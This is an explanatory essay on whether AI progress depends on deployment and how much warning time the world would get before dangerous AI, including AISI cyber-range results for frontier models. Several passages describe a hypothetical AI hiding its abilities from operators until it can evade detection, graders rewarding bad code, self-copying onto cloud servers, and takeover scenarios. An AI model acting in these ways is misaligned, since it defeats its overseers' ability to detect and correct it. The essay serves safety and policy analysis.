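# Deployment-Bound AI Progress and the Warning Time Before Dangerous AI

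## How AI systems learn, and what it would mean for deployment to set the pace

AI progress is deployment-bound if AI can improve only as fast as it spreads through the economy and sends data back to its developers. Deployment here means putting a system to real work for people or firms outside the team that built it. People who worry about dangerous AI are interested in this idea because it affects how much warning the world would get. A system that can become broadly capable only by doing millions of real jobs would improve in view of customers, regulators and competitors, probably over years. If it could do so inside a data centre instead, outsiders might not learn of its abilities until someone used them. Researchers disagree about which of these is closer to the truth, and much of the disagreement is about how current systems learn.

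### From text to release

Most of these systems are language models, which are large neural networks. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, called a weight, that determines how strongly one unit influences another. *Teaching AI to learn*, a lay explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes how the weights start out random and training adjusts them until the network gives useful outputs. Whatever a model learns in training is stored in its weights.

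Training begins with trillions of words of text. The model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that makes the actual next token more probable. This stage, called pretraining, lowers the average of −log p(next token | the tokens before it). The exponential of that average is the model's perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* (2026) that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress.

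Reinforcement learning comes next. The model makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training adjusts the weights so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely. The checker compares answers in mathematics and runs tests on code, while developers rely on human ratings for tone and helpfulness. Much of this training happens in practice environments, which are simulated workplaces with a built-in checker. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies building environments that teach models, for instance, to navigate a web browser or make financial models in Excel. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay on the limits of automated AI research, Tom Reed (2026) relays one supplier's account that an engineer spends a week on each environment and that each environment fixes a single failure somebody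 noticed in a leading model.

How far such practice carries over to skills outside the practice set is disputed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that his company wants enough variety for the model to generalise, as happened with pretraining, and does not aim to cover every skill. GPT-1, trained on a narrow body of fiction, generalised poorly. GPT-2, trained on a wide scrape of the web, could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though nobody had trained it to do so. Reed replies that well over a year of heavy reinforcement learning has produced no convincing sign of a similar jump in generalisation. If Amodei is right, a laboratory can train a model in many skills without collecting data on each one, whereas Reed's view implies that somebody has to collect the data skill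 by skill.

Eventually the developer stops training and freezes the weights. It tests the frozen model for usefulness and dangerous abilities, adds safeguards and releases it. Everyone using that version gets the same weights, and Transformer notes that praising an answer in a chat does not change them. Developers have good reason to keep the weights fixed, because training on new material tends to overwrite old knowledge, often suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Malicious users could also easily corrupt a model that updated on every user's feedback. Improvements therefore reach the public in batches, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) listed among November's releases.

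A finished model may also do a good deal of work before its public release through internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own model for its own work. Anthropic used its model Mythos in-house from February 2026 and released it in June, according to Patel's August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*.

### An AI bookkeeper in January and in June

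Suppose a kitchen tile importer starts using an AI bookkeeper in January. One customer, Harlow, pays several invoices with a single transfer and deducts the freight. In its first week, the system records a Harlow payment as a shortfall and drafts a letter asking for the rest, and the firm's controller corrects it. By June, the system records these payments correctly. This improvement could have come about in quite different ways.

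The simplest explanation is that the system has better notes. In January it saved a line to a file, something like "Harlow pays net of freight; post the difference to carriage", and now software adds that line to the model's input whenever a Harlow payment arrives. Retrieving a page from the firm's accounting manual works the same way. The model's weights are the same in June as in January. Notes are inexpensive, and the controller can read, correct or delete them, but they can hold only what somebody can put into words. Patel illustrates this limit with a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each plays once and leaves written advice for the next, but no student plays well on the first try, however long the line.

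A model can also learn within one session. If the bookkeeper gets the whole ledger at the start of the day, it can pick up the firm's habits from the entries, including habits that nobody wrote down. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, had a context window (the text a model can take in at once) of about two million tokens, or 25 novels by Transformer's estimate. Amodei told Patel that models are very good at adapting within a long window. The bookkeeper does better in June than in January because the ledger is longer. But it loses what it learned when the session ends and has to work it out again the next day.

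The remaining possibility is a lasting change to the weights. The firm, or the developer on its behalf, trains the model on six months of entries and the controller's corrections. Low-rank adaptation, a common method that needs relatively little compute, keeps the original weights frozen and adds a small set of new ones. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for amending recipes but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual. The broader ambition is continual learning, in which a model learns during use and retains what it learned after the session, usually through changes to its weights.

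Deleting the notes and presenting a Harlow payment in an empty session would tell the cases apart, because only the retrained system would book it correctly. The difference matters in a job where an uncorrected mistake in February carries into the opening balance for March. In 2025, Penrose Labs, a research team in New York, built its AccountingBench test around one year of a real business's accounts and asked popular models to close the books. They did badly, as Public Accountant reported in *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. Models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current system would do, but the task is still a fair picture of what a whole job involves.

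AI systems today change lastingly through use only in limited ways. Cursor updates Tab, a model in its coding assistant, several times a day, but Wilf-Townsend's *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) found no laboratory that had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use. Eight months later, Patel still wrote of such a release as a future event. In November 2026, Microsoft added tools to its Foundry platform that let a firm's experts rate the recorded steps of an AI agent, and that apply reinforcement learning to supported models using the firm's own data, according to Dotson's *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (2026). This is close to the tile importer's retraining, but the evidence is a product announcement with no figures on how much the models improve. In a preprint from the same month, a model with 27 billion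 weights edited its own weights directly. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

Even an AI bookkeeper with retrained weights has improved at only one firm. For its lessons to reach other firms, somebody must combine what many copies learned into one shared model. This is called pooled learning, and Patel thinks it may be the harder technical problem.

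### What is missing from the data

By June the tile importer has records it didn't have in January. They show each payment, what the system did with it, what the controller changed, and whether the customer or the auditor later objected. This is deployment data, meaning records of real tasks, actions and outcomes that exist only because an AI or a recorded human did the work. An accounting textbook is not deployment data, and paid demonstrations fall in between. For example, OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models to train its AI. Those sessions record the steps, but no client is waiting for the result and no deal later succeeds or fails.

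Whether anyone needs such records depends on what kind of data is running short. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A developer short of quantity has good examples of a skill but wants more of them, such as more coding exercises at the same level. A developer short of quality has examples of the right skill done to too low a standard, such as a bookkeeping dataset made up mostly of student work. A developer short of coverage has no examples of the skill at all. Forethought gives the example of a developer that has plenty of finished Excel models but no data showing how an analyst builds one step by step.

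Developers can do a lot in-house to improve the quantity and quality of training data. They can generate more exercises, filter out the poor ones, pay experts for better ones, or let a model practise against a checker until its attempts surpass the human examples. It is not clear that any of these methods works when coverage is zero, because there are no examples to filter or multiply, and a checker is hard to write for a skill that nobody in the laboratory understands. Better sample efficiency, which means needing less data to acquire a skill, does not help either if the relevant data does not exist.

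Reed thinks this is the normal condition of work outside software. He asks how good models would be at coding if the internet had never existed, and guesses that reaching their current level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He argues that we are in that position for most tasks. The web has plenty of writing about negotiation, for example, but very few step-by-step records of negotiations and their results. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He grants that coding is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself and the web holds an enormous amount of it. For other tasks, somebody has to do the work and record it, and deployment is the obvious way to get those records at scale.

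Reed concedes that a laboratory could collect training data without deploying its systems, by rebuilding pieces of the economy itself and hiring workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, though he expects that to be slow and expensive. Forethought points out that when a model is weak at some part of AI research, the developer already has full access to the real setting, because that setting is its own work. When AI invents a new technique, there will be no textbooks or code about it to learn from, and Forethought expects this to slow research down. But internal deployment can supply those examples without outside customers.

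### Does ability grow before it spreads, or by spreading?

Amodei described two fast curves to Patel. The first is the capability of AI models. The second, which he places downstream of the first, is the spread of those models through the economy, where legal review, security permissions and old software slow it down. On this view, models gain their abilities in the lab and then spread. Forethought describes a similar order in three stages. Developers first scale up their systems until AI matches people at AI research. A software intelligence explosion follows, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster with little growth in computing power. AI becomes expert in thousands of particular jobs only after that, by learning from data about each.

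Reed objects that this way of talking treats diffusion as something that happens to finished abilities. He holds that for most work outside coding, AI systems develop the ability through diffusion. Patel had described a similar idea in June 2025 on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site, imagining a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" of AIs that learn while doing different jobs across the economy. As his phrase suggests, deployment-bound progress need not be slow, because the term refers only to what sets the pace.

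Suppose a leading developer stops all outside release for two years but keeps training its models and using them in-house. If ability grows before deployment, the models keep improving at everything, and the eventual release is a shock. If ability grows through deployment, the models get much better at programming and AI research but hardly better at running a warehouse. Patel's remark about Mythos applies this second view to a single product: once models learn mainly from use, a developer that keeps one in-house for four months gives up four months of learning to any rival that ships earlier.

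Progress so far does not settle whether deployment sets the pace. Models have improved most in coding, where the training text is a record of the work, tests make results easy to check, and developers use their own product heavily. Someone who favours the laboratory picture can see coding as the first of many fields that AI will master, while Reed can see it as the one field where the usual obstacle was missing.

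### A strong claim and a weak claim

People who find deployment-bound progress reassuring may believe either of two claims. The strong claim is that no AI system will gain a catastrophic ability, one that could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control, without wide deployment first. The weak claim is that AI needs wide deployment to become competent across most jobs but can gain some dangerous abilities without it.

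A single counterexample would refute the strong claim that every catastrophic ability requires deployment, while the weak claim that most jobs require it can survive many exceptions. Anyone who accepts the strong claim should probably accept the weak one too, since a system that could do most jobs without deployment would have abilities that could cause a catastrophe. The weak claim, however, implies the strong one only if each catastrophic ability draws on some skill that only wide deployment can teach. That may well be true of running a secret weapons industry, but it is much less clear for writing software that breaks into other software.

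Reed comes closest to the strong claim. He doubts that a data centre of geniuses cut off from the economy could design mosquito-sized killer drones, and he suggests that policymakers' growing attention to internal deployment may be misplaced. But his thesis concerns superintelligence across all domains, and he exempts coding from it, along with some marketing, communications and legal work. Read strictly, his argument supports only the weak claim. Forethought is in the opposite camp but accepts part of the weak claim, that AI will still need real-world data to learn most jobs, even after an intelligence explosion in a data centre. It disagrees with Reed about how long that learning would take. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year, and it thinks recordings of human workers could supply much of the data.

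The weak claim is that broad competence requires wide deployment, but a single dangerous skill may not. Each skill has its own gaps in coverage, and a few sites may be enough to fill them. A developer that wanted a model to run a chemical plant would need records from some chemical plants, but not from hospitals or law firms. A dangerous skill might need only one willing customer, or a contract that nobody outside hears about.

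## Warning time, and the argument that deployment provides it

The people an AI system could harm need time to respond, whether it learns a dangerous skill from thousands of customers or from one. Warning time is the interval between the first credible sign of a danger and its arrival. A sign is credible if it would persuade the people who have to act on it. If a developer keeps an alarming test result to itself, only the developer gains warning time from it.

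Warning time differs from timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2045 may expect no sign beforehand, while someone who expects it in 2030 may expect three years of obvious trouble first. Warning time also differs from takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because signs of danger can appear years before that climb begins. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming incident that shows a danger while people can still survive it. It is only one kind of sign, since warning time can also begin with a test result or a steep trend, without anybody getting hurt. Researchers have not settled what would count as a warning shot, or for whom. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists this among its open questions, along with how to stage safe demonstrations alarming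 enough to serve as one.

### Counting the months

A long warning is of little use to people who respond slowly, so the quantity that matters is what remains after the response:

usable warning = (date of danger − date of first credible sign) − (recognition lag + decision lag + implementation lag)

The recognition lag is the time the people in charge take to accept that the sign is real. The decision lag is the time they take to choose a response, and the implementation lag is the time before that response has any effect.

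The figures in this example are invented. In January 2030 a government testing institute reports that a model can guide a novice through much of the work of making a dangerous virus. Models that can guide the novice through all of it arrive in January 2032, so the warning time is 24 months. Other laboratories need six months to repeat the test and agree on the result. The legislature then takes nine months to pass a licensing law, and the regulator needs another six to hire inspectors and start enforcing it. The law takes effect in October 2031, three months before the more capable models arrive. If those models arrive in January 2031 instead, the law takes effect nine months too late.

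| Illustrative case (months) | Warning time | Recognition | Decision | Implementation | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long warning | 24 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Half the warning | 12 | 6 | 9 | 6 | −9 |
| Long warning, law already on the books | 24 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Half the warning, law already on the books | 12 | 6 | 1 | 6 | −1 |

A legislature gains eight months if it passes the law in advance and only has to trigger it later. To help governments prepare in this way, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that they imagine a specific emergency, such as an unreleased model copying itself onto rented cloud computers. They could then settle who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers that agency would need.

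Nine months is optimistic for a new law. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A law can also be out of date by the time it takes effect. Some current rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but developers can now make a model more capable by using more compute while it runs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls this general problem control lag, where danger arises because the time between important changes to a system is shorter than the time people need to respond. The formula above misses this because it treats the danger as a single event that doesn't change during the response.

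In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that the date to watch is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. This may come long before any visible harm. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in March and somebody uses the model in an attack in December. Nobody can recall the weights, so the formula should use March as the date of danger. Using December would overstate the warning time by nine months.

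### Christiano's economic doublings

Most arguments about warning time come from an older debate about takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group with an acceleration spread across the wider economy, and thought the second more likely. He called takeoff slow if world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year, doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. AI Impacts, a research group, generalized this: before output doubles in n years, it should already have completed a doubling in 4n years or less.

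At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be an unprecedented upheaval in the world economy. It is slow only compared with scenarios such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fast takeoff, which lasts minutes to days.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He argued that somebody will therefore build slightly worse AI before anybody builds the extremely powerful kind, and that its effects would be almost as large. The world would be in obvious turmoil by the time the most dangerous systems arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

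In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that Christiano's "slow" scenario may well finish at an earlier date than a sudden one, because AI that is useful all along speeds up work on the next AI. Raemon expects policymakers to hear "slow" and conclude that they have plenty of time, and prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

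Other critics object to measuring takeoff by output at all. A commenter on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* thought takeoff would probably be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending mostly on how much value one puts on AI research compared with other mental work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, argued against Christiano in a chat log (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that a system with 95% of the technology may have nowhere near 95% of the impact, since regulation and bureaucracy can stop it from changing anything. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day doesn't get it to patients sooner if approval is the slow part. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

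Kokotajlo's objection bears most directly on warning time. He thinks that the abilities needed to speed up the world economy may differ from those needed to take control of it, and that control could come first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could be worth the money to a political faction that uses it as a secret strategist. New products also need testing and factories, while conquest can be quicker. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against leaning heavily on such analogies, but this one shows that a lasting shift in power can come well before it appears in the growth figures.

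He would judge a takeoff by five other features of the period before the point of no return: whether smaller failures come first, whether the AI systems in use are diverse, whether people are widely worried, whether many projects share the lead, and whether the world is already changing in strange ways. Most of these bear more closely on warning time than output does. A four-year doubling of the world economy would be an unmistakable warning, but ordinary growth would not show that people are safe.

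### Slow, visible and gradual

Much of the comfort people take from deployment comes from treating slow, visible and gradual progress as the same thing. Progress is slow if it takes a long time, visible if people outside the developer can observe it, and gradual if it comes without large steps. It can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Progress could be slow but hidden if great powers entered a kind of cold war and kept their best AI off the market, a case Kokotajlo calls hoarding tech. The systems might improve for years with little effect on economic figures, because nobody could buy them. An AI system might also hide its own abilities. Yudkowsky describes one that can conceal only 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators, so it does nothing suspicious because it expects to be caught. A later system that can conceal everything no longer has that reason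 to wait. Its ability might have grown steadily for years while its behaviour stayed the same until then.

Covid-19 spread around the world within months, even though governments published case counts every day. Yudkowsky cited the pandemic to question whether visible trouble produces a sensible response. He complained that in 2021 regulators were keeping to their leisurely pace, and that rich countries that had secured most of their own vaccines weren't scrambling to build more factories.

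Progress can be both gradual and fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where every point is only a little lower than the one a millimetre away. The essay reports an older estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. According to *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a post on the AI risk blog Planned Obsolescence, a laboratory whose AI could replace all its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times and might reach vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Even smooth progress might shock people outside the laboratory. Ajeya Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the same blog, describes a fast takeoff in which AI's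 mental abilities rise rapidly but smoothly, while physical technology hardly changes until close to the end.

Finally, progress can be smooth on average and still contain a jump in one place. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which added only a little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He also points to the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which came about an hour after a reactor that was almost critical. An index that averages a hundred skills, each scored from 0 to 100, rises by a single point when one of them goes from useless to perfect. The average could therefore look smooth even if a dangerous skill had jumped.

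### Reed's case that ability must wait for deployment

Reed's essay contains the fullest argument that AI has to spread before it can become superhuman in all areas. He starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. His evidence is how uneven AI abilities are: a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He thinks this pattern fits systems that learn whatever their training lets them practise, and fits badly with a single general intelligence that improves every skill together. He therefore sees no reason for the unevenness to end when AI research becomes fully automated.

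Reed next claims that records of real work are missing. He admits that this is partly a guess, but he is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. The usual reply is that future AI will need far less data. Reed doubts that better algorithms have contributed much so far, and cites other researchers who attribute most of the gain in intelligence per unit of computing to better data. His main response is that sample efficiency doesn't help where no data exists, but this depends heavily on the amount being exactly zero. If a laboratory can find even a few hundred good examples of a task, a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency would make them as useful as several hundred thousand, and his argument would be much weaker for that task.

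Simulation is another way round the shortage, but Reed rejects it for two reasons. First, he argues that researchers inside a laboratory cannot tell whether a simulated skill is real. By his account, the software's human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. A model that used such graders to improve itself would keep scoring higher without getting better. This is an example of Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target), which gave the essay its title. Second, drawing on the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, he argues that what customers want and how rivals will react become known only through what they do in a market, so a simulator has no existing information to copy. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game in which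 the plans he spends weeks making are useless by about the fifth minute.

The market argument seems strongest for skills such as running a company or winning an election, where success depends on other people's choices. It is weaker for skills such as breaking into computers, where a test gives a quick, definite result without customers first revealing their preferences.

Reed also considers an AI that is deployed knowing little but learns fast enough to catch up soon. He replies that its designers would need a wide range of real problems to find the best learning method, as evolution had when it produced human learning. This is the least developed part of his case. A laboratory might build a good learning method from coding and mathematics problems, and the dispute is over whether that method would carry over to other work.

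He concludes that AI can't become superhuman in most fields outside coding until it has been laboriously deployed across the economy. He calls this great news, and tells readers to discount his claims because they may reflect wishful thinking. He draws the practical lesson that firms and governments with data about real work have more power than they realise. The essay doesn't explain how slow deployment would give people warning they could use.

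### Erdil and Barnett's "diffuse and salient" takeoff

That link is clearer in an argument from economics. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025), in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, predict that takeoff will be "diffuse and salient". They use "diffuse" to mean that automation will transform a large share of the economy instead of staying mostly within research jobs, and "salient" to mean that most people will notice and the effects will be highly disruptive, for instance through widespread job losses.

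They estimate that research and development (R&D) spending accounts for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, and that the US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Most AI systems will therefore earn their revenue from ordinary work.

Erdil and Barnett then argue that automating AI research alone would probably not set off a software intelligence explosion, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing and say that a similar value in AI research would end the explosion after less than a tenfold gain. A standard economic formula shows why there is a ceiling. Let research output be Y = (½C^ρ + ½R^ρ)^(1/ρ), where C is compute,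 R is researcher effort and ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity. An elasticity of 0.7 makes ρ about −0.43. If C and R both start at 1 and only R grows, R^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y levels off at (½)^(1/ρ), or about five times its starting value. With an elasticity of 1 or above, there is no ceiling. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that the evidence is poor and that AI research may be an exception.

As the last step in their case, they went through 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. Much of the rest involves handling samples, operating equipment or directing long projects. They argue that before AI could do the whole job, it would be able to do most routine jobs, and firms would already be using it for them. Society would go through several waves of automation before AI caused explosive growth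 or dramatic medical progress. Public opinion would shift profoundly in the meantime, so it is a mistake to assume that people will feel about AI then as they do now. They advise planning for a transition over several years or even decades.

The medical scientist is a questionable model for AI researchers, whose automation matters most here. They work on computers, they don't handle toxic samples, and their employers have complete records of what they do. AI could therefore automate their work early, even if it takes longer to automate the work of biologists.

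Reed thinks AI cannot become broadly capable without deployment, whereas Erdil and Barnett think progress will come mainly from more computing power, and that companies will deploy AI widely because that is where the profit is. If Erdil and Barnett are right, deployment will accompany capability but won't be necessary for it. A government that cares more about secrecy than revenue, or a company with patient investors, could build broadly capable AI and not deploy it. The prediction of wide deployment would then be wrong for that developer, which might be the one people most needed to watch.

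### The argument as five premises

Together, these arguments support the hope that deployment will provide enough warning. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. An AI system can gain a catastrophic ability only with data that wide deployment produces.
2. Wide deployment takes years.
3. People outside the AI companies can see its effects.
4. Ability rises in small steps, so society can survive the early failures.
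5. Institutions act on what they see before stopping becomes infeasible.

Reed comes close to premise 1 and infers premise 2 from how laborious deployment is. Erdil and Barnett defend premises 2 and 3 but give less support to premise 5, since they predict a change in public opinion and not any particular action. The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and the chances were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all five were true. The premises aren't independent, though, because decades of slow deployment would also give institutions longer to act. Even if the argument failed, people might get warning from other sources, such as safety tests or employees who speak out.

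If premise 1 is false, the public may get no warning even if the other four are true, because a dangerous system could be developed elsewhere while AI spreads slowly through offices and warehouses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this point about biology, arguing that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anybody can buy it. It recommends that national security policy respond to demonstrated abilities rather than widespread deployment, though it notes that practical obstacles affect how much a new ability helps an attacker. Forethought doubts that deployment is the only source of the data. Premise 1 is the strong claim about deployment. If only the weak claim holds, deployment might still give good warning of catastrophes that need broad competence, such as AI systems taking over the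 running of an economy.

If premise 2 failed, everyone could still see AI entering one industry after another, but the warning would be shorter. In the illustrative case, it would fall from 24 months to 12, and the law would arrive nine months late. Earlier technologies give some reason to expect slow adoption. The speaker in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* defends that general outlook, but only until some discontinuity such as AI improving itself. According to the same scenario study, a graduated policy response to job losses also assumes that disruption takes years, and waiting for the losses before building support would leave workers unprotected.

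Premise 3 can fail even when AI is widely used. A military could secretly deploy a system across its whole organisation. More commonly, people might see the effects of AI and misread them. A fall in the number of bookkeepers shows that AI can keep books, but it is little evidence of whether the same model could shut down a power grid. The recognition lag would then be long, because the public would have plenty of evidence about jobs and very little about the danger. Voters alarmed by unemployment might demand protection for jobs but not limits on dangerous research.

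Premise 4 matters because people learn a great deal from failures they survive. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) defends it by pointing to the wide range between an AI that is powerless and one that could easily take over the world. Microsoft is in the middle of that range, since nobody could easily shut it down and it could not conquer anybody. The paper argues that AI systems would pass through the same range, and that developers could find and fix problems on the way, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu work at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, so they have a commercial stake in the answer. They are replying to Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who hold that engineers get only one try, because an AI strong enough to kill everyone differs in a decisive way from every weaker AI they tested.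 The two sides disagree about whether the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. Patching the faults people have seen does nothing about a fault that appears only once a system is strong enough to get away with it, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that waits until it can hide completely. If he is right, people might not survive the first serious failure, and only signs other than warning shots would help.

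If premise 5 fails, the warning can be long and still useless, because the lags use it up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that problems will arrive far faster than human institutions are designed to handle. Slow deployment also creates a problem, because firms and governments reorganise around AI as it spreads, and switching it off becomes more expensive each year. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how extensive delegation and dependence could gradually reduce people's influence without any single disaster, and how this could become permanent if no realistic way of reversing it remained. For example, a hospital group that has let its billing staff go and handed scheduling to an AI system can still go back in the first year, but by the fifth it may have nobody left who knows how to do the work. So while deployment gives people more time to notice a problem,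 it could also bring the point of no return closer.

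## Dangerous abilities that could come before wide deployment

A developer can teach an AI system a skill without outside customers if it can, in-house, give the system realistic practice and score its attempts correctly. Premise 1, the claim that catastrophic abilities need data from wide deployment, holds only if every such ability fails at least one of these conditions. The abilities people fear most differ a great deal in how well they meet each condition.

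| Ability | What a laboratory can practise on | What scores an attempt | What is hard to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Real software, simulated company networks | Whether the break-in works | Alert defenders, untidy real networks |
| AI research | The developer's own research | Experiments, which cost computing power | Judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing |
| Persuasion | Conversations with paid volunteers | Changes in opinion, money given | Rival campaigns, months of contact |
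| Help with biological weapons | Published biology, expert questions | Supervised work at a laboratory bench | Manual skill, quick results |
| Running organisations | Simulated firms, the developer's own firm | Profit or survival, often years later | Customers, staff and rivals who react |

If a model passes a test for a dangerous ability before its release, its own customers can't have taught it that ability. Earlier deployment may still have contributed, because developers learn from previous models that millions of people have used. They see where those models fail, and some train new models on records of that use. Outsiders mostly can't tell how much this contributed to the ability.

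### Cyber attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and lets models attack them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step range that runs from scouting the network to taking it over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second range, which the earlier version had failed to solve, in 3 of 10. AISI noted that ability can jump noticeably without a new model release.

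Those networks were small and had no defenders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which has stronger protections and no planted way in. The model starts without login details and has to recover a scrambled administrator password from the research division of a fictional company. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models had no internet access. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

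Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several ways the setting favoured the attacker. A configuration error let the models get into internal services that were meant to be harder to reach. No security staff were watching, and AISI had turned off a Windows password protection because it worked badly in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. A senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

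OpenAI reached its own verdict on GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it. Under its safety policy, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

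OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed it on 1 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later, with tighter limits on cyber work.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser, and it produced an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a single file.

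Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a useful check, although the security company worked on it with OpenAI. On 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, with no planted flaws, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so it evidently sets a higher bar for "hardened" than OpenAI does. Astra was also no better than its predecessor at evading detection (52% against 51%). That may be an accident of the test, but evasion depends more than most hacking skills on how a defender behaves, and Reed would expect laboratory practice to help least with skills of that kind.

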